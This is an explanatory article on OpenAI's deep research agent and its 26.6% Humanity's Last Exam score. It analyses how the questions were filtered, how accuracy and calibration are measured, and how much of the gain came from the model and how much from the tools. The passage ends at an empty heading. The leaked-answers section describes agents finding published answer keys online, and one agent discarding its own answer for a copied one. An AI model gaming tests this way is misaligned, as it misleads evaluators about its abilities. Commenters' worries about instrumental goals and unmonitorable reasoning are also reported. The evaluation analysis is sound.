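# OpenAI deep research and its 26.6% score on Humanity's Last Exam

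## Humanity's Last Exam and the scores models had reached by January 2025

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of expert-level academic questions with short, checkable answers. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which produces training data and evaluations for AI developers, released it in January 2025 to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 2 February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. OpenAI reported that deep research answered 26.6% of the exam correctly. The company's earlier model o1 had scored 9.1%. The gap between the two scores is hard to interpret without knowing that the exam's makers chose questions partly because o1 had failed to answer them.

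Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A standard one was MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which covers a broad range of academic subjects. By the time of the new exam, the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, so it could no longer rank them or register much progress. Researchers call such a test saturated. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes its replacement as the final broad academic benchmark in which every question has one definite answer. Dan Hendrycks, a senior author of the paper, had also been the lead author of MMLU. The new exam kept MMLU's breadth and raised the difficulty to graduate level and beyond.

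### Collecting and reviewing the questions

Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organizers offered them a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author, so the paper has hundreds of authors.

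Contributors had to submit the question, its answer, a written solution, the subject, and their name and affiliation. Questions could be based on unpublished research or combine published facts in a non-trivial way. They could not ask for proofs, explanations or opinions, which are hard to grade automatically, or relate to weapons of mass destruction.

Each question also had to be "non-searchable", a rule that matters a good deal for a web-browsing agent. Reviewers were told to give a zero to any question they could find on the web. A later guideline narrowed this to questions found by a simple search and allowed research papers, journals and books as sources, so the rule did not exclude questions whose answers a patient reader could find in the specialist literature. The same guideline told reviewers to mark down questions that were hard only because they required a calculator or running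 code, since the models under test had no tools, meaning a web browser or search engine and a Python interpreter. The exam's makers had in mind a test-taker that works from memory and reasoning alone.

The submission system first tested each question on several leading models. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields. Each question received one to three reviews, in which reviewers scored it from 0 to 5 and sent comments to the contributor, who could revise it. This left about 6,000 candidates, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*. The organizers and the most careful first-round reviewers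 then chose the final questions in a second round.

The organizers estimated that reviewers would need three to five minutes per question, and reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. They mainly judged whether a question was hard, clear and within the rules, and some wrong answers got into the answer key.

The organizers published most of the accepted questions with their answers and held back a private set. Once questions and answers are on the web, a developer may train a model on them, by accident or otherwise. A model that does much better on the public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty has probably memorized some of the public ones. But Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale AI's leaderboard page for the exam, lists no scores for the private set, so this check is mostly theoretical.

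### What the exam contains

Mathematics makes up 41% of the public questions in the final version. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics for 9%, the humanities and social sciences for 9%, chemistry for 7%, engineering for 4% and other subjects for 9%. Contributors could choose their own subject labels, and the fifty most common include classical ballet, chess and trivia.

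About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options. The rest are "exact-match" questions, for which the model must write a short answer, such as a number, a name or a formula. About 14% of all questions include an image that the model has to understand. Models that cannot read images take only the text-only questions.

One of the published sample questions is about a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side, embedded in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. The answer is the number of paired tendons this bone supports. Someone who has dissected hummingbirds or read the right anatomical paper may know it, but it would be hard to work out from general principles. Many of the mathematics questions, by contrast, include all the definitions, and the difficulty lies in the deduction. A total score therefore reflects both rare knowledge and long reasoning,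 which need not improve together.

### The filter

An appendix to the paper by Phan and colleagues lists the models that screened the submissions. GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic screened every question. Two relatives of o1 that do not take images, o1-mini and o1-preview, also screened the text-only questions. An exact-match question passed only if every model failed it. For multiple-choice questions, the appendix allows one model to answer correctly, since that model may have guessed. The main text gives a slightly different rule, under which the models on average had to do worse than random guessing.

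This is partly why the early scores are so low, and Phan and colleagues write that the low scores are "partially by design". If a school set an exam of only questions that last year's top pupils had got wrong, those pupils would do badly on it, and their marks would be a poor measure of what else they know.

The scores are still above zero because language models do not give the same answer every time. If o1 gets a question right one time in five, it has a four in five chance of failing when the question is submitted, and the question is accepted if the other models fail too. When the makers later run the finished exam, o1 has a one in five chance of getting that question right. Across thousands of questions, such cases add up to a few points. The makers kept these questions instead of filtering again, and they warned that small score changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

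The filter's effect is also visible in the multiple-choice questions, which made up about 20% of the first release. Guessing at random among five options would have scored up to 4% on the whole exam, while GPT-4o scored 3.3% in total. A model can score below chance on these questions because people selected them for having wrong options that similar models tend to choose.

Three models that had no part in the screening scored below 10% on the first release: xAI's Grok 2, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The filter alone therefore does not explain the low scores. These models may well share weaknesses with the ones used for screening, but the questions were clearly hard for that whole generation of systems. How much the filter enlarged the later jump to 26.6% is a separate question.

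### Grading and calibration error

Each model receives a question and an instruction to reply with an explanation, a final answer, and its confidence in that answer from 0% to 100%. A second language model then judges the reply. It sees the question, the reply and the entry in the answer key, picks out the final answer, and decides whether it matches the key. It must allow for different ways of writing the same thing, such as a fraction and its decimal, and for a small margin of error in numbers. It must not solve the problem itself or argue for any answer other than the one in the key. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge finds a match.

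An HLE score measures agreement with the answer key, so a model gets no credit for a correct answer if the key is wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper on how benchmarks reward guessing, lists HLE among the tests that give no credit for "I don't know". A model optimized only for accuracy should therefore always guess.

The stated confidence goes into a second measure, calibration error, which captures how far a model's confidence departs from how often it is right. A well-calibrated model that claims 50% confidence on a batch of questions gets about half of them right. To compute the error, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and forms the root mean square of the gaps:

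calibration error = √( Σ (share of answers in the group) × (confidence − accuracy)² )

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It reports 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 6 right, so its accuracy there is 10% and the gap is 80 points. It reports 50% confidence on the other 40 and gets 4 right, a gap of 40 points. The calibration error is √(0.6 × 80² + 0.4 × 40²), or about 67 points. The model's overall accuracy is 10%, so if it had reported 10% confidence on every question, its calibration error would have been zero with the same number of wrong answers.

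That last case is a fair objection to how Phan and colleagues use calibration error. They treat a high error as a sign of hallucination, the habit of confidently stating false things. The 2026 paper on guessing counters that calibration error only measures how badly a model estimates, after answering, its chance of being right. A model could eliminate its calibration error and still answer every question it cannot solve.

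### The scores, and why there are two sets of them

The table gives the results for the first release and, where the *Nature* paper lists them, for the final version. All figures are percentages, and none of these models had tools.

| Model | Accuracy, first release | Calibration error, first release | Accuracy, final version | Calibration error, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3 | 92.5 | 2.7 ± 0.6 | 89 |
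| Grok 2 | 3.8 | 93.2 | not listed | not listed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 88.9 | 4.1 ± 0.8 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.0 | 93.1 | 4.6 ± 0.8 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.2 | 93.9 | not listed | not listed |
| o1 | 9.1 | 93.4 | 8.0 ± 1.1 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only subset) | 9.4 | 81.8 | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 73 |

The three best scores on the first release all belong to reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models used more computation because they generated far more text per question than the others. DeepSeek-R1 had a narrow lead, but it was tested only on the text questions. On those same questions, o1 scored 8.9%, half a point below R1.

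The calibration errors are, if anything, more striking than the accuracies. A model that is right 9.1% of the time can have an error of 93.4 only if its stated confidence was near 100% on almost every question. The judge records 100% when a reply states no confidence, which may raise some of these figures. Phan and colleagues expected accuracy to rise, and thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

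Published accounts give the number of questions as 3,000, 2,700 or 2,500, and each figure was correct at some point. The first release had 3,000 public questions, according to the paper of 24 January 2025. A later version of the paper by Phan and colleagues gives 2,700. On 3 April 2025 Scale Labs announced that the exam was final at 2,500 questions and renamed the earlier version "HLE-preview". Before finalizing the exam, the organizers paid outsiders to report errors, under a program that ended on 21 March. They removed the questions with confirmed errors, along with some that were easy to find on the web, and replaced some of them from a reserve of good questions.

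This is why o1 has two scores, 9.1% on the first release and 8.0% on the final version. The judge also changed, from GPT-4o to o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, so the change in questions may not fully explain the lower score. Scale Labs warns that a different judge or prompt can change the verdict in borderline cases, such as how precise a number has to be. The 1.1-point difference is only as large as the margin of error on the 8.0%, and Scale Labs described model performance on the two versions as similar. OpenAI compared deep research's 26.6% with o1's first-release score of 9.1%.

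## What OpenAI launched and reported in February 2025

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, with a limit of 100 queries a month. A user writes a request, answers a few clarifying questions, and gets a notification when the report is ready. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), described the underlying model as a version of o3 optimized for web browsing and data analysis. OpenAI had not yet released o3, the successor to o1, so the 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam was the first score for both a new model and a new set of tools.

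### Training

At the time, developers usually built agents by writing out the sequence of steps. A program might get search terms from a language model, run the search, and send the results back to the model for a summary. Josh Tobin, who worked on deep research, had built agents this way at a startup. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, he said that this approach quickly produces a prototype but soon fails in real use, because the programmer cannot foresee every situation and nobody has trained the language model for the particular decisions it has to make.

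OpenAI trained deep research with end-to-end reinforcement learning. The model attempts a whole task, including the searches and any Python code, and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. Over many attempts, the choices that tend to lead to good outcomes become more likely. No programmer specifies when the model should search again or give up on a page. Isa Fulford, one of the two research leads, told Sequoia Capital that the project began about a year before the launch. OpenAI's methods for training reasoning models were working well on mathematics and science, and her team tried them on browsing.

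OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety document published three weeks after the launch, gives more detail about the model's training. OpenAI created new browsing datasets for it. Some tasks had a known correct answer, while others were open-ended and came with a list of criteria for a good response. A second model reasoned step by step before grading each attempt against the answer or the criteria. Through this training the model learned to search, click, scroll, read files, run Python, and combine material from many websites.

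The training tasks with known answers have much the same form as HLE questions, which also have one correct answer and which a language model grades. OpenAI had therefore trained the agent to find single answers as well as to write long reports, but this is not evidence that it trained the agent on the exam itself.

### One run, step by step

OpenAI published part of a log of deep research working on a question from GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions for AI assistants. The task is to find the one conference paper published in the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2012 that does not mention plasmons, a kind of electron wave in metals, and to name the nano-compound it studies.

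The agent first searched for nanoparticle papers in the journal from that year. Filters on the publisher's website led it to one conference paper, on plasmonic crystals. It then reached a page that it apparently could not open, so it looked for a cached copy and searched for specific phrases. This led it to four conference papers, some of which it could rule out because they mentioned "plasmonic". It traced the papers to a 2012 meeting of the European Materials Research Society, opened what looked like a page collecting them, checked a laboratory's news archive for a list, and then broadened its search again. The published part contains nine searches and ten page visits. OpenAI hid the rest to keep the answer secret.

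This excerpt has no Python step. OpenAI's example of a query that would need one asks what percentage of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics went to Sweden. The agent has to find the medal counts with its browser and then pass them to Python, because the Python tool has no internet access. On HLE, Python can also help with questions that require no search. In mathematics, for instance, a short program can sometimes check a calculation or work through many cases.

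### The launch table

OpenAI published nine HLE scores. The last two columns below contain the information that OpenAI put in two footnotes.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Questions | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3 | all | none |
| Grok 2 | 3.8 | all | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | all | none |
| Gemini Thinking | 6.2 | all | none |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.1 | all | none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.4 | text-only subset | none |
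| OpenAI o3-mini (medium) | 10.5 | text-only subset | none |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 13.0 | text-only subset | none |
| OpenAI deep research | 26.6 | all | browsing and Python |

The first six figures match those Phan and colleagues published in January. The new entries were o3-mini, which OpenAI had released two days earlier, and deep research. "Medium" and "high" are settings for how long o3-mini reasons before it answers.

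The footnote on the text-only subset probably matters little, since o1 scored almost the same with and without the image questions. The footnote on tools matters a great deal, because deep research could look things up and run code, while the other seven models answered without tools, as the exam's makers had intended.

OpenAI did not report a margin of error, a calibration error on the exam, or a score for the same model with its tools switched off. With 3,000 questions, the margin of error on a score of 26.6% is about 1.6 points in either direction, so luck cannot explain the lead. The missing score without tools is a more serious omission, because readers cannot tell from the table alone how much of the lead came from the better model and how much from the browser and Python.

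OpenAI reported that the largest gains over o1 were in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics, but gave no figures by subject. It credited the model with "effectively seeking out specialized information when necessary". That is plausible for the humanities, where an answer may appear in only one obscure source. It is less convincing for mathematics, the exam's largest subject, where stronger reasoning or the use of Python could have helped more. Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on the exam, guessed the day after the launch that deep research helped most in medicine, classics and law.

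### 192%, 183% or 105%

News coverage reduced the table to a single growth figure. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Deep Research smashes records for the world's hardest AI exam* (2025) reported a 183% improvement in less than two weeks. McKenna's *Fortune* article, *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), called it a nearly threefold jump.

The percentage increase depends on which earlier score is compared with deep research's 26.6%. From o1's 9.1%, the increase is (26.6 − 9.1) / 9.1, or 192%. TechRadar started from DeepSeek-R1's 9.4%, which gives 183%. From the 13.0% of o3-mini on its high setting, the best score before deep research, the increase is 105%.

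Of the three models, deep research's score looks best against o1, partly because the exam's questions were chosen in part because o1 got them wrong. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were not used in that screening. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that the screening makes models released after the exam look better than they deserve. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his comment in *We’re in Deep Research*, a review from the week of the launch.

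The o3-mini baseline avoids that problem, and deep research roughly doubled its score, which was the best earlier result. The comparison is still uneven because o3-mini is a smaller model than o3 and had no tools. TechRadar also acknowledged that search made the comparison "slightly unfair".

These percentages are large partly because the earlier scores were so low. By the same formula, the increase over GPT-4o is 706%. The share of wrong answers fell by only about a fifth, from 90.9% for o1 to 73.4% for deep research. The "two weeks" in the headline is also misleading, because it is the time between the exam's publication and the launch of a product that OpenAI had been developing for about a year.

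### GAIA and the internal expert tasks

HLE was the only standard academic benchmark in the announcement. OpenAI also reported results on GAIA, whose questions come in three levels of difficulty and often require browsing and other tools. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 67.92 | 67.44 | 42.31 | 63.64 |
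| Deep research, one attempt | 74.29 | 69.06 | 47.6 | 67.36 |
| Deep research, consensus of 64 attempts | 78.66 | 73.21 | 58.03 | 72.57 |

For the last row, the model attempted each question 64 times, and its most common answer counted as its final answer. This helped most on the hardest questions, where it added more than 10 points. On many of those questions, the model evidently reached the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, but not reliably. ChatGPT subscribers get one report per query, so the single-attempt figures are closer to what they would experience.

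With one attempt per question, deep research beat the previous best GAIA result by less than 4 points, a far smaller lead than on HLE. The earlier leaders on GAIA presumably had tools as well, since the benchmark is very hard without them. *Agents Go Deep*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, built an imitation of deep research in 24 hours without any new training, and that it scored 55.15%. Existing models with a browser could thus already answer many GAIA questions. OpenAI found that GAIA's answers had leaked onto the web, and it blocked several sites for its test.

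OpenAI also tested deep research on an internal set of expert-level tasks, and experts in each field judged that it had automated hours of difficult manual work. In one task, a chemist asked how mixtures of gases dissolve in glassy polymers and how well a standard model predicts this. Deep research answered with equations, sources, and a discussion of the model's weaknesses, and OpenAI estimated that this saved four hours.

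The agent nonetheless failed most of the tasks. OpenAI plotted its success rates on charts whose axes end at 20% or 25%. The pass rate rose with the number of tool calls OpenAI allowed, on a chart that ran to 80 calls. It also depended more on a task's estimated economic value than on the hours a person would need. The effect of tool calls matters for the HLE result because an agent's score depends partly on how long its developer lets it work, and OpenAI did not state the limit it had set for the exam.

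### Admitted limitations

OpenAI warned that deep research sometimes invents facts or draws wrong conclusions, though less often than earlier ChatGPT models in its internal tests. It can also have trouble telling authoritative sources from rumors. Its confidence was poorly calibrated, and it often failed to convey uncertainty. The models in the January paper had the same weakness, which web access evidently had not fixed.

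According to OpenAI's system card, deep research answered 86% of questions correctly on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, compared with 55% for o1. Its hallucination rate was 13%, compared with 20% for o1. OpenAI considered 13% an overestimate because some answers marked wrong were more up to date than the answer key. But in a test for social bias, deep research was right on only 63% of the ambiguous questions, which give too little information to answer, compared with 96% for o1. OpenAI noted that deep research was much less likely to choose "unknown" when that was the correct answer.

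An outside assessment, FutureSearch's *The first release of a Deep Research tool failed to live up* (2025), likewise found that the agent often stated wrong answers with confidence. The agent also tended to rely on company blogs and low-quality pages written to rank high in search results. Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, pointed out that readers can catch most invented facts by following the citations, but cannot easily notice an important fact that the agent's searches missed.

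### The missing system card

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February without a system card, the document in which it describes a model's risks and the safety tests it has run. It had published one on 31 January for o3-mini, a less powerful model than the o3 that deep research used. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, regretted that there was not even a brief discussion of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Mowshowitz argued that the launch went strongly against the spirit of commitments AI companies had made at the White House and in Seoul to publish safety information for all significant new public models.

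OpenAI replied on 3 February in a note added to the announcement. It said it had carried out safety testing and governance reviews on the early version of o3, rated it "Medium" risk, and run further tests on the dangers of browsing. It promised to publish a system card when it extended access to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month.

Mowshowitz understood OpenAI's position to be that it tests a model before any release, but has to publish the results only when the model reaches Plus users, free users or outside developers. He rejected the distinction because anyone willing to pay $200 could already use deep research. His objection is strongest for misuse that takes only one determined person. The price and the monthly limit do more to prevent large-scale misuse, such as mass-produced propaganda.

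OpenAI published the card on 25 February, the day Plus subscribers got access. It rated deep research "Medium" in all four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI's rules didn't allow it to release a model rated above "Medium". Deep research was the first OpenAI model to be rated "Medium" for cybersecurity.

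## How much of the gain came from the model, the tools and leaked answers

In February 2025, commenters on an online forum about the risks of advanced AI disagreed about what had produced the 26.6%. One suggested that most of the gap between deep research and the other models in OpenAI's table might come from tools, which the others lacked. Another thought the gain came mostly from o3, a stronger model than any of the others. Neither could check, because OpenAI had not published a score for o3 on its own.

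A third commenter doubted that a test without tools would mean much. Many of the older models could not use tools, and OpenAI had trained deep research mainly to use them. Without its browser, the agent might even do worse than the version of o3 that OpenAI had started from. That is a good reason to test deep research with its tools, but it doesn't settle what to compare it with. Others proposed giving the older models a browser and Python too. One pointed out that o3-mini had already solved 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, using Python. If simple tools could also help on Humanity's Last Exam, earlier models had been capable of more than their scores suggested.

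OpenAI later became stricter about comparing models that use tools with models that don't. When it released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that o4-mini with Python scored 99.5% on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and warned against comparing this with the scores of models without tools. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with the ability to operate websites. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) compared the agent with o3 with browsing switched on, because the agent could always browse. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the agent answered 91.4% correctly and o3 95.4%. By this standard, the fair comparison for deep research in February would have been with another model that could browse.

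The dispute also mattered to people worried about end-to-end reinforcement learning, because developers would have less reason to train agents this way if careful prompting of an ordinary model could match deep research. Some commenters feared that such training encourages instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding interruption, which are useful for almost any task. They also feared that a model rewarded only for results might stop reasoning in readable English, which would make it harder to monitor.

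In an early comparison on GAIA, Hugging Face's imitation of deep research, which used o1 without any new training, scored about 12 points lower than the original. Deep research's advantage could have come from its o3 model, its training, or both.

### o3 with and without tools

Better evidence came with the release of o3 on 16 April 2025. The technology news site Beebom (2025) reported that o3 scored 20.32% on HLE without tools and 24.9% with them. Scale Labs also lists a score of 20.32% for o3 on the exam's leaderboard, with a margin of error of 1.58 points.

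These two scores fall between o1's 9.1% and deep research's 26.6%, so they divide the 17.5-point gain into three steps. The table shows a 95% margin for each difference, calculated as if the two scores being compared came from independent samples of questions.

| Step | Scores (%) | Difference (points) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From o1 to o3, both without tools | 9.1 to 20.3 | 11.2 | ±1.9 |
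| From o3 without tools to o3 with tools | 20.3 to 24.9 | 4.6 | ±2.3 |
| From o3 with tools to deep research | 24.9 to 26.6 | 1.7 | ±2.3 |

By this estimate, the better model accounts for 64% of the gain, tools for 26%, and everything else for 10%, so the commenter who credited o3 was closer to right. The 4.6 points from tools are still a real gain, since they are twice the margin of error. The last step, from 24.9% to 26.6%, could be chance. With about 2,500 questions, the margin of error on the 24.9% alone is 1.7 points either way, as large as the step itself.

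The margins are probably somewhat too wide, because both o3 scores presumably come from the same questions, and an unusually easy or hard selection would have raised or lowered both. But the margins only account for chance, and the three steps also have some systematic problems.

OpenAI very probably tested o3 on the final version of the exam, whereas it had tested deep research on the first release. o3's score of 20.32% corresponds to exactly 508 correct answers out of 2,500, and no whole number of correct answers out of 2,700 or 3,000 rounds to that figure. On the final version, o1 scored 8.0%, o3 scored 20.3% without tools, and o3 scored 24.9% with them. The model therefore accounts for 12.3 points of the 16.9-point gain, or 73%, and tools account for the other 4.6. The change of questions makes little difference to the main conclusion, but deep research can't be placed on this scale without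 a score on the final version.

The table's o3 score also comes from the April version, which had two more months of development than the early version deep research used. If the early version was weaker, scoring say 18% without tools, then the model contributed about 9 points instead of 11, and tools and browsing practice contributed more.

Deep research, however, works for 5 to 30 minutes, while o3 usually answers in under a minute even when it uses tools, according to OpenAI. OpenAI also found that deep research solved more of the company's internal expert tasks when it could make more tool calls. The longer search should have raised its exam score, though its older model should have lowered it. These and other differences partly cancel out, so the 1.7-point gap does not measure the value of deep research's special training.

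FutureSearch reported that deep research did worse than ChatGPT with o3 and search on Deep Research Bench, a test of web research. This is some evidence that deep research had no lasting advantage over the later o3, and it is consistent with the last step being small. Training with tools may still have mattered, because OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to teach the April version of o3 when and how to use tools, and both of o3's HLE scores come from a model with that training.

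The split between model and tools also depends on which change comes first. The table starts with the model upgrade and then adds tools. Giving o1 a browser and Python first, then replacing it with o3, could give a different split. A stronger model may gain more from tools because it chooses better searches or recognizes useful pages more often, but it may also gain less because it needs to look up less.

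### How the filter widened the gap

The exam's makers kept only questions that o1 and several other models failed, which lowers those models' scores relative to any later model. As a simplified example, suppose two models can each answer half of 1,000 questions, and whether one can answer a question is unrelated to whether the other can. An exam-maker then discards every question the first model answers correctly. On the remaining 500, the first model scores zero if it repeats its earlier answers, while the second scores 50%, even though the two did equally well on the full set.

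Real models learn from much of the same text and miss many of the same questions, so the effect on HLE must be smaller. DeepSeek-R1 provides a rough check because it was not used in the screening, and it scored only half a point more than o1 on the text-only questions. If the two models were about equally capable, screening lowered o1's score hardly more than R1's. Screening may still have lowered the scores of that whole generation of models by favoring questions that exposed weaknesses they shared and o3 had overcome.

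The other available baseline is o3-mini, which was also not used to screen the questions and scored 13.0% on its high setting. Deep research scored 13.6 points higher, with 7.3 of those points coming from the model, 4.6 from tools and 1.7 from the rest. With this baseline, the model's share of the gain falls from 64% to 54%, but some of its 7.3 points reflect o3-mini's smaller size.

The 4.6-point gain from tools does not depend on a comparison with an older model, so it cannot come from the disadvantage that the filter gave o1. Selecting questions that every model failed from memory may still have made a browser more useful, since such questions may depend on obscure facts. But the makers' rules against searchable questions and mere calculation made tools less useful.

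### Scores before and after training on search

A model's score also depends on how well it has learned to use its tools, and separating the model from the tools leaves this out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a search agent that the Chinese company built on an internal version of its Kimi model. In June 2025 Moonshot reported that the agent's HLE score had risen from 8.6% before training to 26.9% after it, and credited end-to-end reinforcement learning for almost all of the increase. The finished agent took 23 reasoning steps per task on average and explored more than 200 web addresses.

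Moonshot started with a model at about o1's level on this exam and ended slightly above deep research, without switching to a much stronger model like o3. Its 18.3-point gain is about four times the 4.6 points that o3 gained from using tools. This gives some support to the prediction that reinforcement learning on whole tasks would be powerful.

Moonshot's comparison between 8.6% and 26.9% isolates the effect of training only if the model had the same search tools in both tests. Otherwise, some of the increase came from the tools. Moonshot also tested its agent more than four months after deep research, by which time more material about the exam could have appeared online.

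Moonshot also reported that the agent's score rose to 40.17% when it had four attempts at each question and a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The agent could therefore sometimes answer questions that it usually got wrong. Reinforcement learning can make those occasional successes more common, which may be how the training works.

The same difficulty affects any attempt to measure an agent's ability by removing its tools. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) compared the HLE scores of Perplexity's search agents with web search on and off. The company's most thorough agent, Sonar Deep Research, scored roughly three times as high with search as without it, whereas tools raised o3's score by less than a quarter. How much a browser helps therefore depends heavily on the model that uses it.

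### Leaked answers

A browser can also raise an agent's score by letting it look up the answer key rather than research the question. Most of the exam's questions and answers are public, so searching for a phrase from a question may lead the agent to a copy that includes the answer. Han and colleagues call this search-time contamination. It differs from the older problem of training a model on test questions, because the model need not have seen the answer before the test begins. In one of their examples, the agent worked out an incorrect answer, found a copy of the exam online and gave the answer from the copy instead.

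OpenAI knew that leaked answers were a problem when it launched deep research, since it had blocked sites containing them for its GAIA test. Its announcement mentions no such step for HLE. Three weeks later, OpenAI explained in the system card why keeping test questions out of the training data is no longer enough for an agent that can browse. It gave the example of hacking exercises in which the model must find a secret string in a vulnerable system. Copying the string from a published solution is clearly cheating, but it is less clear how to count an attempt in which the model comes across part of a solution, or some of the system's source code, without looking for the answer.

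By April, OpenAI had adopted two safeguards for HLE. It blocked websites where it had caught models finding answers, and a second model checked each attempt for pages whose main purpose was to give the exact answer. An attempt that used such a page counted as wrong. Scientific papers, manuals and reputable articles were acceptable, even if they contained the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes the same safeguards for the agent OpenAI released in July.

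The 24.9% for o3 with tools was calculated after these penalties, and some of the penalized attempts might have succeeded without the suspicious page. If OpenAI applied no such penalties to deep research in February, they could account for part of the 1.7-point difference between that score and deep research's 26.6%. The penalties may also make 4.6 points a slight underestimate of what tools can add.

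To measure the scale of the problem, Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three Perplexity agents on HLE and two other benchmarks in May and June 2025. They chose Perplexity because its service lets customers block websites and restrict searches by date. They recorded every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question as contaminated if a page's address contained both "huggingface" and "hle". AI researchers commonly share test questions on Hugging Face, and other users had uploaded copies of the exam there without the official copy's access restrictions.

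| Agent | Usable questions | Contaminated questions | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 2,500 | 84 | 3.36 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 2,497 | 86 | 3.44 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 2,379 | 80 | 3.36 |

Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research scored 20 points higher. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, leaked copies on Hugging Face added about half a point to an agent's score on the whole exam, since 3.4% of the questions were contaminated (15 × 0.034). Half a point can decide which of two close competitors ranks first, but it is small compared with the 17.5-point gain.

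The true effect on these agents may be larger, since the check misses copies on other websites, blog posts that discuss a question, and uploads with unusual names. The researchers therefore also limited searches to pages published before the exam. Scores were lower than with unrestricted search, especially for Sonar Deep Research, so newer pages had evidently helped, and some of them may have contained the exam's answers. But scores stayed well above those without search, so most of the benefit came from material that already existed. The date filter is imperfect because some pages lack the information it relies on.

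None of these figures comes from OpenAI's deep research. Han and colleagues also tried search tools from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that they almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because they could not read the site's previews. OpenAI also ran its test within about ten days of the exam's publication, so copies and discussions had little time to spread. Leaked copies therefore probably contributed very little to the 26.6%, though OpenAI has published no count that would confirm this.

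### Questions that a search could answer

Even without a leak, a question can be too easy for a browsing agent if an ordinary web page states the answer. The benchmark's makers had tried to exclude such questions from the start, but reviewers had only a few minutes for each one. In the months after the release, the makers looked for the ones they had missed by running the questions through small and full-size versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar, with and without web search. They flagged a question as potentially searchable if a model got it right with search and wrong without it. People then checked each flagged question and removed the ones whose answers were easy to find.

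Deep research took the exam before this clean-up. On the 3,000 questions that Phan and colleagues first released, every 30 searchable questions it got right by looking up the answer added one percentage point to its score. About 50 such questions would be enough to explain its whole 1.7-point lead over o3 with tools, and about 140 would match the 4.6 points that o3 gained from its tools.

Scale Labs said that models scored about the same on the final version as on the earlier one. This is reassuring about models that work from memory, but it is weak evidence about deep research. The models in the makers' published results had no browser, so removing easily searched questions did not hurt their scores, but it could have lowered the score of an agent that had one.

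The search for such questions could also miss some, because it flagged a question only if one of its fairly quick search models found the answer. A more persistent agent might find answers that those models missed. In April, OpenAI's monitor was still rejecting attempts at HLE questions. Most of the rejected attempts involved problems whose exact solutions were available on several websites unrelated to the exam.

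## What forecasters took from the jump, and how later scores compared

Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, called it plausible that models could exceed 50% by the end of 2025 in the first version of their paper, dated nine days before deep research launched. They pointed to earlier benchmarks, on which models had gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores in a short time. They did not specify whether the models could use tools, though every model in their own results worked without them.

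"Humanity's Last Exam", the paper that introduced the benchmark, says that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with checkable answers. It adds that a high score alone would not suggest that a model could do research on its own, or that it was an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

### Who cited the 26.6%, and for what

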